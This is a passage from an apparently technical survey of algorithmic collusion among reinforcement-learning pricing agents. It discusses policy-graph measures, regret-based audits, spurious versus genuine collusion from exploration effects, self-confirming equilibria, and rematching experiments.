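Maximum betweenness is more informative, but I doubt that it detects punishment as such. Every state on a route to the attractor has a higher count than the state before it, because all the routes through the earlier state also pass through it. The state with the highest count is therefore always one step from the attractor. In the three-price example, that state is the price war. With 15 prices, trained sellers usually raise their prices over several periods after a deviation, so the last state before the attractor may have prices close to the settled level.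 In the most collusive runs at a discount factor of 0.95, the median count was 223 out of a possible 224. This shows that nearly all the routes merge before they reach the attractor, but they may merge while prices are already rising back to the settled level.

Bottlenecks can also remain when collusion mostly disappears. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired agents that had not trained together, the collusion index averaged only 0.14, but maximum betweenness still averaged 89. Maximum betweenness had almost no correlation with profits among those pairs.

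### Pairs with identical maps and different incentives

Eschenbaum and Meylahn compared their measures with profits but did not calculate whether the learned pairs were in equilibrium, which no measure based on arrows alone could establish. The table below describes four pairs in the pricing game with 15 prices and a discount factor of 0.95. In each pair, both sellers follow the same rule.

| Rule | States in the basin | Maximum betweenness | Attractor in-degree | Best-response gain |
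|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge 1.47 | 225 | 1 | 225 | 0 |
| Always charge 1.78 | 225 | 1 | 225 | About 10% |
| Charge 1.78 if the last prices matched, otherwise 1.54 | 225 | 211 | 15 | 0 |
| Charge 1.78 if the last prices matched, otherwise 1.74 | 225 | 211 | 15 | About 5% |

The two pairs that ignore the past have the same pattern of arrows, but only the pair charging the competitive price is in equilibrium. The two pairs that respond to mismatched prices also have the same pattern as each other. A punishment price of 1.54 makes undercutting unprofitable, but at 1.74 the punishment is so mild that a seller does better by undercutting permanently and accepting the punishment.

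All four pairs have a global basin, but only two are in equilibrium. The geometry that Calvano and colleagues and the 2026 audit both found is therefore compatible with either explanation of high prices. To choose between the explanations, a tester has to calculate incentives.

If each state is labeled with its two prices, the map contains both policies in full, because the prices at the end of an arrow are the ones the sellers chose at its start. A tester who also knows the discount factor and the profit from each pair of prices can compute a best response exactly. This calculation has to include moves that the map doesn't show, because the arrows cover only what happens when both sellers follow their policies, and a deviating seller can set any price against its rival's next price.

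Whether the policies form an equilibrium also depends on the discount factor, which the map does not show. For the pair that punishes with 1.54, a single price cut gains 0.031 and then costs 0.071 in the next period. Sellers with a discount factor below about 0.44 would find the cut worthwhile, even though their policies and the arrows on the map would be the same.

According to Eschenbaum and Meylahn, Zhou's *Beyond Price Traces* (2026) classifies attractors by their price level and the size of their basins, and studies ways to remove the high-priced ones. An anonymous disclosure, *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026), describes a similar procedure. It scores each attractor by how far its average price lies between the competitive and monopoly levels, weights the part of the score above a threshold by the share of states in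 the basin, and adds up the results. The total reasonably summarizes where prices will end up from a random start. However, it would be the same for all three pairs that settle on 1.78, so it does not test for equilibrium either.

All of these methods require the policy's action in every state, which soon becomes impractical. Three sellers that choose among 15 prices and remember three periods have about 38 billion states. Eschenbaum and Meylahn note that sampling the states would reduce the work but could miss the off-path responses that matter. They propose their measures as a screen for deciding where to investigate further, and say that a positive result would not be a finding of collusion.

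### What a record of play leaves out

A price history shows only the parts of a response map that play reached. Once two sellers have settled on a constant price, the history covers one state out of 225 and reveals one entry in each seller's policy. Each of the other 224 entries could be any of 15 prices, so 15²²⁴ policies per seller fit the record perfectly. Some of these policies punish a price cut harshly, some never react, and another million periods at the same price would not eliminate any of them.

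Players don't have to carry out a threat that works, so it doesn't appear in the record of play. Econometricians call this an identification problem because even unlimited data would not settle the question.

Records that include deviations are more useful. A learning agent's exploration produces many deviations, but mostly early in training, while both policies are still changing. A punishment observed after 100,000 periods may have disappeared by the time the agents settle, and by then they explore too rarely to show whether it has. In real markets, prices also move with demand and costs, so a price cut that follows a rival's discount may not be a response to it.

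In the experiments reported in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, participants built simple models to fit histories of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When several strategies fitted equally well, they tended to choose one that punishes. An economist looking at a chart of steady high prices may also be inclined to explain them by punishment.

### Estimating strategies from human players' choices

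Experimental economists have long faced this problem with human subjects, whose strategies they can't read from a table. They usually start with a list of candidate strategies and assume that each subject follows one of them with occasional errors. They then estimate the share of subjects using each strategy by finding the shares that make the observed choices most likely.

The method depends on off-path choices, those made after someone has defected. Suppose that subjects make an error 10 per cent of the time and that two of them cooperate for ten rounds. Always cooperate, grim trigger, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift all give each player's ten choices a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so these rounds don't help to distinguish between the strategies. Now one player defects once and goes back to cooperating. The other defects in the next round and then cooperates again. Only tit-for-tat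 predicts both of these responses. The other three strategies each predict one of the two, so the record is nine times as likely under tit-for-tat as under any of them.

*Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2019) reports an experiment in which subjects revealed their strategies directly, so that estimates based on their choices could be checked. Most of the strategies were always defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Statistical methods recovered the strategies fairly well from choices alone, but only under certain conditions.

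Those conditions may be hard to meet with trained agents. Pairs that have settled on cooperation provide no defections to learn from. Another difficulty is that the estimate can only divide the population among the listed candidate strategies. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared Q-learners with people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that the algorithms often use different strategies, which lead to different behaviour both on and off path. A list drawn up for human subjects could therefore fit an algorithm's record well and still mispredict its response to a deviation. Strategies that involve chance need even more data, since one choice in a state isn't enough to tell how often the player would make it. According to *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, most human subjects use such strategies, though less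 so as they gain experience.

Even with a perfect estimate of what the players do, a researcher must still calculate whether each player's strategy is a best response. For human subjects, the calculation can also include what each player expected. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked subjects during the game for their beliefs about the other player, and used the answers to infer which strategies the subjects thought they faced. Beliefs about the other player's next action were generally accurate, with some systematic errors. With data on both strategies and beliefs, a researcher can tell whether a player misjudged the opponent or responded badly to a correct judgement, which is rarely possible from choices alone.

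An investigator who can query a program doesn't need to estimate its strategy. Calvano and colleagues note that they know exactly what their agents would do in any circumstances. Estimation from records is for cases where an authority can't get that access.

### Auditing a seller's regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, avoid the identification problem by testing instead whether a seller set prices close to the best available in each round, given what its rivals charged in that round. This test doesn't depend on how the rivals would have reacted later, so it doesn't require knowledge of off-path behaviour.

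The audit measures calibrated regret. Take all the rounds in which the seller charged a certain price, and find the one replacement price that would have earned the most over those rounds if the rivals' prices had stayed as they were. Do this for each price the seller used. If σ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each price, and uₜ(p) is the seller's profit in round t from charging p, then

calibrated regret = the highest value, over all rules σ, of the average over rounds of [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

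A simpler measure would compare the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. Hartline and colleagues show that this is too lenient. In their example, one seller can recognise customers who will pay only a low price. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would earn it more, so it passes the simpler test. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

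Calculating regret requires knowing how much the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. The 2024 audit therefore requires the seller's program to choose its price at random in every round, giving each possible price at least a small probability, and to log the price, the resulting sales and the probabilities. If the program charges 1.62 in 2 per cent of rounds, the auditor multiplies sales in those rounds by 50, counts zero in all other rounds and takes the average. The result estimates what average sales would have been if the seller had always charged 1.62. The log would also contain rivals' reactions to many unexpected prices, which is the evidence that ordinary price histories lack, but the audit doesn't use it.

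When every seller has zero calibrated regret, their prices form a correlated equilibrium of the single-round game. This is a pattern of joint prices in which no seller, after seeing the price assigned to it, would prefer to charge a different one. So the audit tests for an equilibrium of the single-round game, not of the repeated game. Hartline and colleagues regard high-price equilibria of the repeated game as collusive.

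In all three pairs that settle on 1.78, a seller would have earned 0.031 more per round by charging 1.62 while its rival stayed at 1.78. Their regret is therefore the same, and an audit with a stricter threshold fails all three. The audit does not distinguish the pair held at that price by a credible punishment from the pair in which neither seller would react to a price cut. This may be an advantage for a regulator who wants to prevent high prices, but the audit does not show why the prices are high.

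The audit is more vulnerable to uncertainty about costs. A regulator seldom knows a seller's exact cost, so Hartline and colleagues use whichever cost in a plausible range makes the seller's regret lowest. In the pricing game, each seller's true cost is 1, but if it were about 1.35, a price of 1.78 would be the best reply to a rival's price of 1.78. If the regulator's range extended that far, all three pairs would pass with no regret.

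Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found this in simulations of Q-learners that had settled on high prices. The audit correctly reported high regret when the regulator knew the cost fairly precisely, but it reported low regret when the range of possible costs extended far beyond the true cost. They suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in the market.

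Their version of the audit also no longer requires sellers to charge every price some of the time. When the data leave a seller's regret uncertain, the auditor assumes the highest value consistent with the data. A seller that had charged 1.78 in every round would probably fail, since its record contains no evidence that other prices would have earned less. An audit result applies only to the run of the program that was audited. They also construct a market in which one seller leads a rival's learning algorithm to charge high prices in a substantial share of rounds. Both sellers profit, and both would pass a test based on the best single price, which strengthens the case against that simpler measure of regret.

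Sellers with low calibrated regret may still be coordinating. Hartline and colleagues allow sellers' prices to move together, because sellers often respond to the same information, as when all the hotels in a business district charge more on weekdays. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes a scheme that exploits this allowance. Each seller's prices, considered alone, have the same distribution as under competition, but the sellers profit by coordinating which prices they charge at the same time. Regret-based audits did not distinguish the scheme from honest play, because the coordination raised no seller's regret above its level in an honest market. Lawful use of shared software could produce the same pattern in the data, so the paper recommends that authorities estimate how many independent decision-makers set prices in a market.

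## Can agents settle on cooperation that no equilibrium supports?

An agent without memory cannot punish its rival for deviating, because it cannot tell whether the rival has deviated. No threat can deter an agent with a discount factor of zero, because punishment reduces only future profit. If both agents lack memory, or both ignore the future, they are in equilibrium only when they play a one-round equilibrium in every period. If such agents keep their prices high, at least one of them is giving up profit, and the threat of punishment cannot explain why. Several teams have tested such agents and found that they sometimes cooperate.

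### High prices without patience

In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) simulated two sellers of an identical product that cost 2 to supply. Customers bought one unit in total if the price was at most 10. The sellers chose among 100 prices and gave no weight to future profits, so in equilibrium they would charge just over 2.

When each seller updated only the value of the price it had just charged, as Q-learning normally does, prices settled far above cost. When each seller also worked out what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and updated all the values at once, prices quickly fell to the equilibrium level. Asker and colleagues call the first method asynchronous and the second synchronous.

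A constructed example shows how the first method can leave a seller relying on an outdated value. A seller tries a price of 8 a few times while its rival is charging less. It sells nothing, so its value for 8 falls to nearly zero. Later, both sellers happen to charge 9 in the same period and split the customers. Each earns 3.5, which is more than any other value in its table, so both charge 9 again. Charging 8 would now earn 6, but the seller updates its value for 8 only when it charges that price. A synchronous learner would have computed the 6 after a single period at 9.

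Synchronous learning requires the seller to know its rival's price and how customers respond to prices. Asker and colleagues found that prices also fell a great deal when sellers knew only that demand falls as price rises. Random experiments lowered prices less. Having five sellers instead of two nearly removed the problem of high prices.

Asker and colleagues also trained patient sellers that could react to past prices. Asynchronous sellers often reached the monopoly price, and synchronous ones settled lower but still above the competitive level. They compared these results with those of sellers that could not react to past prices, and concluded that a significant part of the price increase had nothing to do with punishment.

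### Starting values and random exploration

Calvano and colleagues responded in a 2023 note that distinguished two kinds of collusion. It is "genuine" if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains the high prices, and "spurious" if the agents merely miss opportunities to earn more. They traced the spurious kind largely to the way the sellers explored. Asker and colleagues had set every starting value in the table very high. A seller with such a table tries one price after another because each earns less than the table predicts, and it stops when a price earns as much as predicted. It never returns to a price that did badly only because of when the seller tried it.

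To test this, Calvano and colleagues used a market with identical products, a cost of 1, a monopoly price of 2 and 15 available prices. With very high starting values, memoryless sellers settled well above cost. With neutral starting values and random exploration, they almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, and never more than one step higher, at about 1.16. That higher price is also a one-round equilibrium on this grid, because each seller earns 0.079 there and would earn only 0.071 by undercutting to 1.07.

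When sellers remembered one period but had a discount factor close to zero, prices again stayed high if the starting values were very high and were competitive if the sellers explored randomly. As the discount factor rose, the randomly exploring sellers charged more, eventually earning over 80 per cent of monopoly profits.

These results show that agents can settle on high prices that no equilibrium supports, and that enough random exploration can prevent this when each agent has only 15 values to learn. The exploration parameter in the note, β = 4 × 10⁻⁴, gives each of those values more than 150 random updates. For sellers with one period of memory, the same β would give about 0.2 updates per value, compared with 20 in the 2020 experiment, counted the same way. This β is a hundred times the one used in 2020, so it may be a misprint or apply only to the memoryless sellers. If it applied to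 all of the sellers, the patient ones hardly explored at all, and their high prices would be poor evidence of genuine collusion.

The amount of exploration may also explain why Asker and colleagues had less success with random experiments. They kept the high starting values and allowed experiments for only twice as long as their original sellers had taken to settle. Calvano and colleagues found that when they mixed the two methods, prices moved closer to cost as they relied more on random exploration.

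Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, reports that memoryless sellers charge more than the competitive price even in the original 2020 market, and concludes that the collusion there was never genuine. In the 2020 experiment, memoryless sellers earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid would explain, since rounding the competitive price up to the next grid point would alone give a profit gain of about 12 per cent. The disagreement is therefore about how high memoryless prices are. If they are just above the competitive price, they do not show that punishment is irrelevant at a price of 1.78.

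Lambin's explanation is that sellers form their values while their rivals are experimenting. When all of them stop experimenting at about the same time, those values become outdated but change slowly. If two memoryless sellers in the 2020 market both stopped at 1.58, the best price against a random rival, each would earn 0.265, and a seller that cut its price to 1.52 would earn only about 1.4 per cent more. An error of that size in its value table is enough to keep a seller from finding the better price. Both sellers would then stay at 1.58, with a profit gain of 37 per cent.

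### Linked errors

Agents can also keep cooperating while they continue to experiment. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied a prisoner's dilemma in which each of two agents has 2 dollars and either keeps them or puts them into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally. If both contribute, each earns 2g, and if neither does, each earns 2. If only one contributes, it earns g and the other earns 2 + g. Keeping the money therefore earns 2 − g more than contributing, whatever the other agent does.

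The agents had no memory, so each kept two values, one for cooperating and one for defecting. In the simulations they chose at random 10 per cent of the time, used a discount factor of 0.9 and started with very high values. They learned to defect when g was low, but when g was high they cooperated most of the time, with short bursts of joint defection.

This happens because the two values change at different speeds. According to Banchio and Mantegazza's formula, when g = 1.8 both values stay near 35.1, a level that a steady reward of 3.51 per round would maintain.

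1. While both agents prefer to cooperate, each defects at random in 5 per cent of rounds. Defecting then earns 3.71 on average, so its value creeps upwards.
2. When the value of defecting passes that of cooperating, both agents start to defect. Defecting now earns only 2.09 on average, because the other agent is doing it too.
3. Each agent now updates the value of defecting in 95 per cent of rounds, so that value falls about 134 times as fast as it rose. The value of cooperating barely changes, because the agents seldom cooperate.
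4. Cooperating soon looks better again, and both agents return to it.

At these settings, the formula implies that the agents prefer to cooperate in more than 99 per cent of rounds. Banchio and Mantegazza call the effect spontaneous coupling. Each agent experiments independently, but its estimates depend on what both agents do, so the two agents' errors rise and fall together.

The effect provably disappears if the exploration rate is at least 1 − √((2 − g)/g), which is 0.67 for g = 1.8 and 0.18 for g = 1.2. Below that rate, the starting values determine whether the agents end up cooperating. The proof applies to an idealised version in which each update is tiny and both agents start with the same values, though the paper's simulations showed similar cycles.

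Synchronous learning removes the link. If each agent updates its values for both actions in every round, the gap between the value of defecting and the value of cooperating moves steadily towards 2 − g, because defecting earns that much more whichever action the other agent takes. The gap ends up positive, so both agents defect.

### Prices that lock in when exploration ends

In the pricing experiments, exploration fades out, so agents can stay at one price permanently. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) attributed apparently collusive prices to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategies. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) gives exact conditions for this kind of lock-in among sellers that remember one period.

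Suppose that experiments have ended. Sellers will charge a given high price forever if two conditions hold:

- In the current state, and in the state where everyone has just charged the high price, every seller's table ranks that price first.
- In the second of those states, no seller's value for another price exceeds what it would earn by charging the high price forever.

The first condition makes every seller charge the high price now and in the next period. From then on, each seller updates only one entry, which moves towards the true value of staying at that price. The second condition keeps that entry from falling below the others. Neither condition depends on whether a price cut would be profitable. A seller whose table undervalues the cut never corrects the error.

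These conditions suggest one reason why sellers in the 2020 market lock in at high prices more easily than at low ones. Calvano and colleagues started each entry at the total discounted profit its price would earn against a rival that always chose at random. The highest starting value is about 6.28, or 0.314 per period, for a price of 1.58. Two sellers at 1.78 earn 0.322 per period, for a total of 6.44. Once they have learned this value, they could stay at 1.78 even if every other value in the row were still at its starting level. At the competitive price they would earn a total of only 4.46, so untried prices would look better and they would keep trying them.

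If the starting values are never updated, lock-in requires a price of about 1.74 or more. The pairs in the 2026 audit settled at about 1.775 on average, which is suggestive but not conclusive. In the 2020 experiment, each entry received about 20 random updates, which left its starting value with little weight. But many of those updates came while the rival was still choosing mostly at random, so they would have taught the seller values similar to the starting ones.

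Chica and colleagues also show that lock-in can happen when every entry starts at zero. All the sellers might, by chance, charge the high price in every period of exploration. They would learn that it makes money and never find out what a lower price earns. The proof establishes only that lock-in has a positive probability, and it counts only this one path. For two sellers and 15 prices, its lower bound on that probability is at most 1 in 50,625, so it doesn't show that lock-in is common. The same argument works for the competitive price.

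Sellers locked into the same high price can respond very differently to a deviation. If the high price ranks first in every state of their tables, they never punish, and they are in Nash equilibrium only if the high price is an equilibrium of the one-round game. If the competitive price ranks first in every state except the locked-in one, they are playing grim trigger, which is subgame perfect when they are patient enough. Chica and colleagues give conditions for both cases but do not estimate how often learning produces either.

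They describe the lock-in from an all-zero table as spurious, since the sellers have never tried to undercut. That fairly describes how the prices arose, but the frozen policies might still happen to form an equilibrium. Almost every off-path state has only zero entries, and Chica and colleagues' sellers choose at random among equal values. Suppose two such sellers have locked in at 1.78 in the 2020 market. A seller that undercuts gains 0.031 once, but its rival then chooses at random, and the seller can earn at most about 0.314 per period instead of 0.322. Overall, it loses about 0.12 by undercutting.

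These two sellers are therefore in Nash equilibrium without having learned anything about punishment. They are not in subgame-perfect equilibrium, because after a deviation they could do better than choose at random. By the same reasoning, two sellers that had settled on the competitive price would not be in Nash equilibrium. Either could raise its own profit from 0.223 to 0.314 by moving away from that price, because its rival would then choose at random.

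### Finer price grids

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think fading exploration explains most of what they found, because most of each table then keeps its starting values or reflects only a few early samples. To test this, they trained 1,024 pairs at each of four grid sizes, each for 2 million periods over the same price range.

| Prices on the grid | Entries per table | Average collusion index (prices) |
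|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.23 |

The index falls as the grid becomes finer, as they predicted. The standard deviation across pairs also falls, from 0.13 with 15 prices to less than 0.003 with 100 or 200. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that prices stay above the competitive level even on the finest grid.

The prices on the two finest grids probably reflect a lack of learning more than any remaining coordination. In 2 million periods, an agent with 8 million entries can update at most a quarter of them. An index of 0.23 or 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which has the highest value in an untrained table if the starting values assume a random rival. If the audit used the same starting values as the 2020 experiment, nearly all these pairs ended close to where they started.

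The experiment therefore confirms that the outcome depends on how much experience agents have per entry. It is less clear that a lack of exploration causes the high prices on the 15-price grid, because less experience per entry led to lower prices. Agents seem to need a fair amount of learning to reach 1.78, even if they then stop before finding the profitable deviation.

### Does cooperation that vanishes with impatience show equilibrium?

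One reason for calling the 2020 results genuine collusion was that profits depended on the sellers' patience. The profit gain fell from over 80 per cent at a discount factor of 0.95 to 16 per cent at 0.35. We would expect a fall if punishment sustained the prices, because impatient sellers give less weight to future losses.

Incentives alone did not require so large a fall. With grim trigger, sellers at a discount factor of 0.35 could sustain a price of 1.85, which yields about 97 per cent of the possible profit gain. Milder punishments work only if sellers are more patient. The one-period drop to 1.54 described earlier works only above a discount factor of about 0.44. The observed fall is therefore consistent with equilibrium if the sellers had learned short punishments.

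As the discount factor dropped below 0.35, however, the profit gain rose slightly. Equilibrium theory predicts the reverse, since the highest profit that threats can sustain shrinks as sellers become less patient. Calvano and colleagues suggested that the discount factor also changes how fast the agents learn. When an agent keeps choosing the same action in the same state, the Q-learning update becomes

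new Q = (1 − α(1 − δ)) × old Q + α × reward

Old information therefore loses a share α(1 − δ) of its weight at each update. With α = 0.15 and a discount factor δ of 0.95, the share is 0.0075, and an old reward loses half its weight after about 92 updates. With δ at 0.35, the share is 0.0975, and the reward loses half its weight after about 7 updates. An impatient agent bases its estimates on a much shorter stretch of experience, which makes those estimates noisier while its rival is exploring.

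Impatience also makes a profitable price cut easier to discover. Cutting from 1.78 to 1.62 adds 0.031 to one period's profit. At a discount factor of zero, this is about 10 per cent of the value the agent is estimating. If the agent's estimate for 1.62 starts at that price's value against a random rival, two tries while the rival charges 1.78 would be enough to make the cut look better. At a discount factor of 0.95, the same gain is about 0.5 per cent of the value being estimated, and the agent must also learn the value of the states that follow. A habit that lasts because agents fail to notice a better price should therefore weaken with impatience too, even if no agent punishes another.

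Adjusting the learning rate would only partly separate these effects. A rate of 0.0115 at a discount factor of 0.35 keeps α(1 − δ) at 0.0075, but an entry would then keep 79 per cent of its starting value after 20 random updates, compared with 4 per cent at the original rate. Exploration would have to last about 14 times as long to compensate. Calculating best responses to the frozen policies at each discount factor would be more informative, because the calculation doesn't depend on how fast the agents learned.

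### Which of these outcomes are self-confirming?

In a self-confirming equilibrium, agents can be wrong about how others would react to moves that are never played. A patient seller can therefore qualify if it stays at 1.78 because it wrongly expects a price cut to start a price war. Two patient sellers without memory that have settled on one high price can also qualify, as long as neither knows that its rival cannot react.

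A seller with a discount factor of zero cares only about this period's profit, so its expectations about later periods can't justify a high price. It has seen what its rival charges, and if it also knows how customers respond to prices, it knows that undercutting would raise its profit. The high prices that Asker and colleagues found for such sellers are therefore not self-confirming in this sense.

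They could qualify under a looser definition that also allows sellers to be wrong about their own profits from prices they aren't charging. This definition suits Q-learners better because they know nothing about demand. Asker and colleagues show that the resting points of asynchronous learning satisfy a related concept, experience-based equilibrium, which Fershtman and Pakes introduced in 2012. The resting points of synchronous learning satisfy a stricter version. Chica and colleagues compare their locked-in sellers to a seller that Rothschild studied in 1974, which doesn't know the demand for its product. Even if that seller experiments optimally, it may settle permanently on a price that isn't the most profitable.

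Patient sellers can easily meet the standard for self-confirming equilibrium. At a discount factor of 0.95, a seller that expects a harsh enough price war if it deviates has reason to keep almost any steady price that earns it more than the profit its rival could hold it down to. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's suggestion that their pairs are self-confirming is therefore plausible, but it doesn't narrow down how those pairs would respond to a deviation.

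The cycles in Banchio and Mantegazza's game do not meet even this standard. During the cooperative phases, each agent still defects at random about once in 20 rounds, and the other usually still cooperates in the next round. Both agents therefore have repeated evidence that a single defection earns a higher payoff and goes unpunished. They do not act on it because each keeps only one value for defecting, which mixes those rounds with the rounds when both agents defected.

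## Must equilibrium cooperation survive a change of partner?

Sellers that have learned to keep prices high together usually stop doing so when they meet a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take this as evidence against the sellers having learned to punish, because an agent that knew how to deter price cuts should be able to deter any partner from making them. Several teams have found the same collapse, so there is little doubt about the result. Their inference from it is weaker, because two agents can be in perfect equilibrium with each other and still cooperate with nobody else.

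### Rematching with learning off

Rematching pairs trained agents with partners they did not train with. If the tester also freezes the policies, the result depends only on what each agent learned in its own training.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso drew 2,000 random matchings from their 1,024 audited pairs and averaged the long-run price over all 225 starting states. Their price-based collusion index was 0.669 with the original partners and 0.134 with new ones. In 7.4 per cent of the matchings, prices ended below the competitive level. Eschenbaum and Meylahn also rematched pairs to check their measures, and their profit-based index averaged 0.65 before rematching and 0.14 after. An earlier study, *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* by Eschenbaum and Zahn, found that collusion consistently broke down in new pairings and that prices tended towards the competitive level. According to Lopes de Moraes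 and De Losso, a 2022 version of that study used a 20-price grid and agents whose training had differed only in the random seed.

The usual explanation is that agents overfit to their partners. An agent gets most of its late experience in the few states that its partner's behaviour leads to. A new partner leads it into other states, where the values in its table are little better than guesses. Eschenbaum and Meylahn found that rematched pairs had 2.4 attractors on average, compared with 1.3 for pairs that had trained together, so final prices depended more on starting prices. Lanctot and colleagues described the problem in 2017, before anyone applied it to pricing, and used the term "joint policy correlation" for the way independently trained policies fit the partners they learned with.

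The index falls even when the new partners agree on which price to charge. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents from pairs that had settled on the same price, it fell just as far, to 0.138. Suppose that in two separate pairs both sellers had settled on 1.78. A seller from each pair, starting from 1.78, would go on charging 1.78 forever, since that is what each table prescribes in that state. The average is low because it covers all 225 starting states, and most of the others no longer lead to the shared price, since the new partners have no common way of getting back to it.

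### Rematching with learning on

In their version of the experiment, Calvano and colleagues switched off exploration but let the rematched agents keep updating their tables. The average profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then rose again as the agents adjusted to each other. They settled in less than a tenth of the time the original training had taken, at a somewhat lower profit gain than before. Switching exploration back on restored the original level.

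The initial fall agrees well with the frozen tests. If both sellers charged the price at 0.134 on the price index, their profit gain would be about 22 per cent. The recovery is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the agents had kept something useful from their first partnership or only that agents of this kind learn to collude fairly quickly.

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) trained 1,000 Q-learning policies in 500 pairs, rematched them, and let them learn for 10,000 rounds, which is about three months if sellers change their prices every 15 minutes. Policies that had colluded with their training partners reached a profit index of around 70 per cent with new partners when they learned at a rate of 0.5. Agents that started from random policies and learned at the same rate reached about 65 per cent against each other, so most of that collusion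 evidently didn't require earlier experience of colluding.

These figures also depend on settings unrelated to the trained policy. Luo and colleagues rescaled the agents' Q-values before rematching them, and collusion was lower when the rescaled values were pessimistic. Collusion largely disappeared when one seller had lower costs and each team could choose which kind of policy to deploy. A rematch with learning on therefore tests the learning process at least as much as the trained policies.

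Agents also don't seem to become better at cooperating in general. Eschenbaum and Zahn found that even after agents had learned with a series of partners, further learning restored collusion only with the current one.

### Scripted partners

A tester can also replace the partner with a hand-written fixed rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso put each of their 2,048 frozen agents against nine such rules. The collusion index averaged 0.155, compared with 0.67 when the agents played their training partners. It ranged from 0.12 against a seller that always charged the competitive price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price.

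Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined grim trigger more closely. Play has to begin with both sellers at the cooperative price, because a grim-trigger partner that starts from a random state will usually treat the first price it observes as a defection and punish from the outset. From that cooperative start, 1,577 agents (77 per cent) undercut the partner within four periods, triggered the permanent punishment and never returned to cooperation. They conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent.

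Until somebody undercuts, a grim partner charges the same prices as a partner that would never react. A frozen agent with one period of memory is therefore in the same state with both and must treat them alike. The test can show whether the agent happens to avoid undercutting the partner's cooperative price, but not whether a threat it knew about would deter it from undercutting.

It would also help to know how often an untrained agent undercuts, because the audit included a random-table control for the forced-deviation test but not for this one. If an agent's table contained random prices and the partner treated seven of the 15 prices as undercutting, the agent would set off the punishment within four periods about 80 per cent of the time. The true figure depends on which prices the partner treats as undercutting, but 77 per cent is not obviously different from chance.

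### Equilibrium pairs that do not mix

Equilibrium is a property of a set of policies, so its definition does not specify how one of those policies will behave with other partners. Two grim-trigger pairs in the 15-price game illustrate this.

In the first pair, each seller charges 1.70 if both charged 1.70 in the last period, and the competitive price of 1.47 otherwise. The second pair follows the same rule with 1.85 in place of 1.70. At a discount factor of 0.95, both pairs are subgame perfect. In the first pair, the best price cut raises a seller's profit by 0.017 for one period and then lowers it by 0.084 in every later period. In the second pair, the gain is 0.051 and the later loss is 0.114 per period. The punishment is credible because it repeats the one-round equilibrium.

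Now take one seller from each pair. If each opens at its usual price, the first charges 1.70 and the second 1.85. Neither sees the pair of prices that its rule requires, so both charge 1.47 from then on. Starting both at 1.70 doesn't help, because the second seller responds with 1.47, and starting both at 1.85 fails because the first seller does. All 225 starting states lead to competitive prices within two periods.

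Someone could object that grim triggers are fragile even at home, where only one starting state leads to the high price, whereas trained pairs return from almost anywhere. Two forgiving rules answer this:

- **Rule A:** charge 1.78 if both sellers last charged 1.78 or both last charged 1.47. Otherwise charge 1.47.
- **Rule B:** charge 1.78 if both sellers last charged 1.78 or both last charged 1.51. Otherwise charge 1.51.

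Two sellers that both use rule A, or both use rule B, return to 1.78 from every starting state after at most one period of punishment. Both pairs are subgame perfect. A price cut gains 0.031, but the single period of punishment costs about 0.10 under rule A and 0.09 under rule B. Refusing to carry out the punishment gains almost nothing and leads to another round of punishment.

A seller using rule A and one using rule B stay at 1.78 only if they start there. From any other start, each ends up waiting for its rival to match its price, which is 1.47 for the seller using rule A and 1.51 for the one using rule B. Averaged over all starting states, the price index is 0.67 for each original pair and about 0.03 for the mixed pair. A change of partner can thus cause a larger collapse among agents in exact subgame-perfect equilibrium than it did among the audited agents, even when the original pairs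 had settled on the same price.

In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, any equilibrium strategy for one side is in equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other, so failure to transfer would be good evidence against equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues make a related point about board games, where almost everything a program learns in practice is useful against new opponents. By contrast, sellers in pricing games also have to coordinate, and there are many equilibria to coordinate on, even in the three-price game that Eschenbaum and Meylahn studied.

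### Cooperation that transfers but is not an equilibrium

The 2022 version of Eschenbaum and Zahn's study also found a way to make collusion survive rematching. Each agent could base its price only on its own last price and could not see its rival's, according to descriptions by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso and by Eschenbaum and Meylahn. An agent with so little information about its rival has less opportunity to overfit to it.

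With learning off, this kind of collusion is certain to survive a change of partner. After the first price, each seller's price depends only on its own previous price, so changing the partner can't change what either seller charges.

Like sellers without memory, these sellers can't punish a rival, so steady collusion between them is not an equilibrium. If both have settled on 1.78, either could earn more by permanently undercutting the other, without needing to observe it. Of all the rematched agents in this literature, these sellers cooperate most successfully with new partners, even though they are among those with the least reason to cooperate.

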